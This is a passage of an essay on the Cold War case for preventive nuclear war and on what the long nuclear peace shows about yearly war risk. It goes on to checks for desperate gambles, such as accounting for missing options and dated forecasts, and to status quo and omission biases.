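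The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, even at the risk of war. In a talk at Westminster School in November 1948, he listed three possibilities if Soviet policy remained aggressive: war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a much more destructive war afterwards, or submission. He later denied having supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he accepted that he had favoured threatening it and said he didn't regret doing so.

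According to *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, he said in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test, the US navy secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, which he said would make them "aggressors for peace". Days later Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases within a week if ordered to. The Truman administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson.

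In September 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if an endless arms race were going to drive the country into war or dictatorship, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best available moment. By the end of 1954, his administration had officially ruled out preventive war.

A high chance of a later war was neither necessary nor sufficient for the argument for preventive war to work. Suppose a preventive war would have killed 10 million people and a later one 200 million. If the preventive war was certain to end the danger, it would have meant fewer expected deaths than waiting as long as the later war was more than 5% likely. But a preventive war that killed 50 million people and had only a one-in-five chance of ending the danger would have meant more expected deaths than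 waiting, even if the later war was otherwise certain.

There were good reasons to doubt that a preventive war would end the danger. In May 1949, an American military committee led by General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. NSC 68, a major statement of American strategy from April 1950, also said it was doubtful that a surprise attack would be decisive, and that Soviet forces could still overrun much of Europe and Asia.

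Russell's three possibilities also left out what happened. The diplomat George Kennan had proposed in 1947 that the United States patiently contain Soviet expansion until the Soviet system mellowed or broke up. The two countries spent four decades in a dangerous standoff, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without the great war that supporters of preventive war had feared.

### What decades of peace can show

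Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By December 2026, 77 years had passed since the first Soviet test. The chance of getting through that period without a nuclear war depends on the yearly risk:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 93% |

This record is very strong evidence against a constant risk of 10% a year, which would have made war nearly certain within a few decades. It is much weaker evidence for distinguishing between smaller risks. Someone who began by thinking 1% and 0.1% equally likely should now think the lower figure only about 67% likely.

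The risk also varied widely from year to year. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If the lower figure was right, those few weeks were about as dangerous as 40 years at 1% a year. A one-in-three risk of war still leaves a two-in-three chance of avoiding it, so the absence of war doesn't show that Kennedy was wrong.

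Another difficulty is that people can look back only on disasters that somebody survived. Yudkowsky (2008) suggests that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it. Maier and colleagues make a similar point about people considering a risk of their own death. This problem matters less for the early nuclear age, because an attack like the one Harmon's committee studied would have left most of humanity alive to record it. The long peace is therefore evidence about the danger in those years, though it is weaker evidence about wars that might have killed everyone.

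The peace that followed refutes the claim that a nuclear war was nearly certain to come soon, but not the argument that a 5% chance of a much worse war was enough to justify an attack. Better replies to that argument are that an attack probably wouldn't have ended the danger and that containment was safer.

### Checking a desperate argument

Russell's talk shows why anyone who says there are only two or three options should have to account for the others. Asking someone who opposes the plan to list the options is a useful way to find any that are missing.

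People should estimate the danger of the alternative separately, ideally before they discuss how good success would be. The estimate should include a probability and a time period. "War is nearly certain" could mean a 90% chance within five years or a 1% chance every year forever, which would support very different policies. Putting numbers on both options also makes it harder to treat a one-in-10,000 danger like one fifteen times larger, as many of Perfors and Van Dam's participants seem to have done.

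The bank example suggests filling in a separate column for each group the decision affects. If declining is ruinous only for the people making the choice, somebody else should make it, or at least be able to veto it. A table for preventive war would have needed columns for Soviet civilians and for the Western Europeans the Soviet army might have attacked in retaliation.

Supporters of a gamble should also say beforehand what evidence would change their minds. In December 1960, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. He was wrong, but his forecast had a deadline, so everyone could see that it had failed. Snow was arguing for limits on nuclear weapons, so a belief that war is coming doesn't by itself support striking first.

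### Caution has biases too

Supporters of going ahead can reply that these checks all apply to the case for acting, while people also make mistakes that favour doing nothing. One is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever is already in place. In experiments that William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser published in 1988, people who imagined inheriting money were more likely to choose an investment if they were told the money was already in it.

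Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal or greater harm from failing to act. In a 1990 study by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, participants considered a vaccine against a disease that would kill ten in every 10,000 children. Many would refuse the vaccine even if it killed fewer children than the disease. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb later questioned how common this bias is in real vaccination decisions, so someone who declines a risky option may not have it.

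People can also overlook the danger of carrying on as they are. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes experiments in which many people offered nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss, apparently because they treated its probability as zero. Someone who thinks this way may overlook the risk of going without a new project, even if they clearly see the risk of pursuing it.

Perfors and Van Dam suggest that people might accept vaccines more readily if doctors emphasised that refusing one is risky too. That message is true and worth giving, but their experiments also show how the same kind of message could help persuade people to take a bad gamble, because those who hear that both options are dangerous may stop asking which is worse.

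In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to change something in one direction should ask whether changing it in the other direction would also be bad. If they think both would be, they need a reason to believe that the present level happens to be the best one.

A similar way to check a dangerous choice is to imagine that the default is reversed. Suppose a project with a 60% risk of ruin is already under way, and stopping it would carry an 80% risk. Someone who would let it continue but would refuse to start it at the same odds needs a reason for treating the two cases differently. They might have a good one, such as a moral objection to imposing the risk on people who haven't agreed to it, but that is not an argument that declining is safer.
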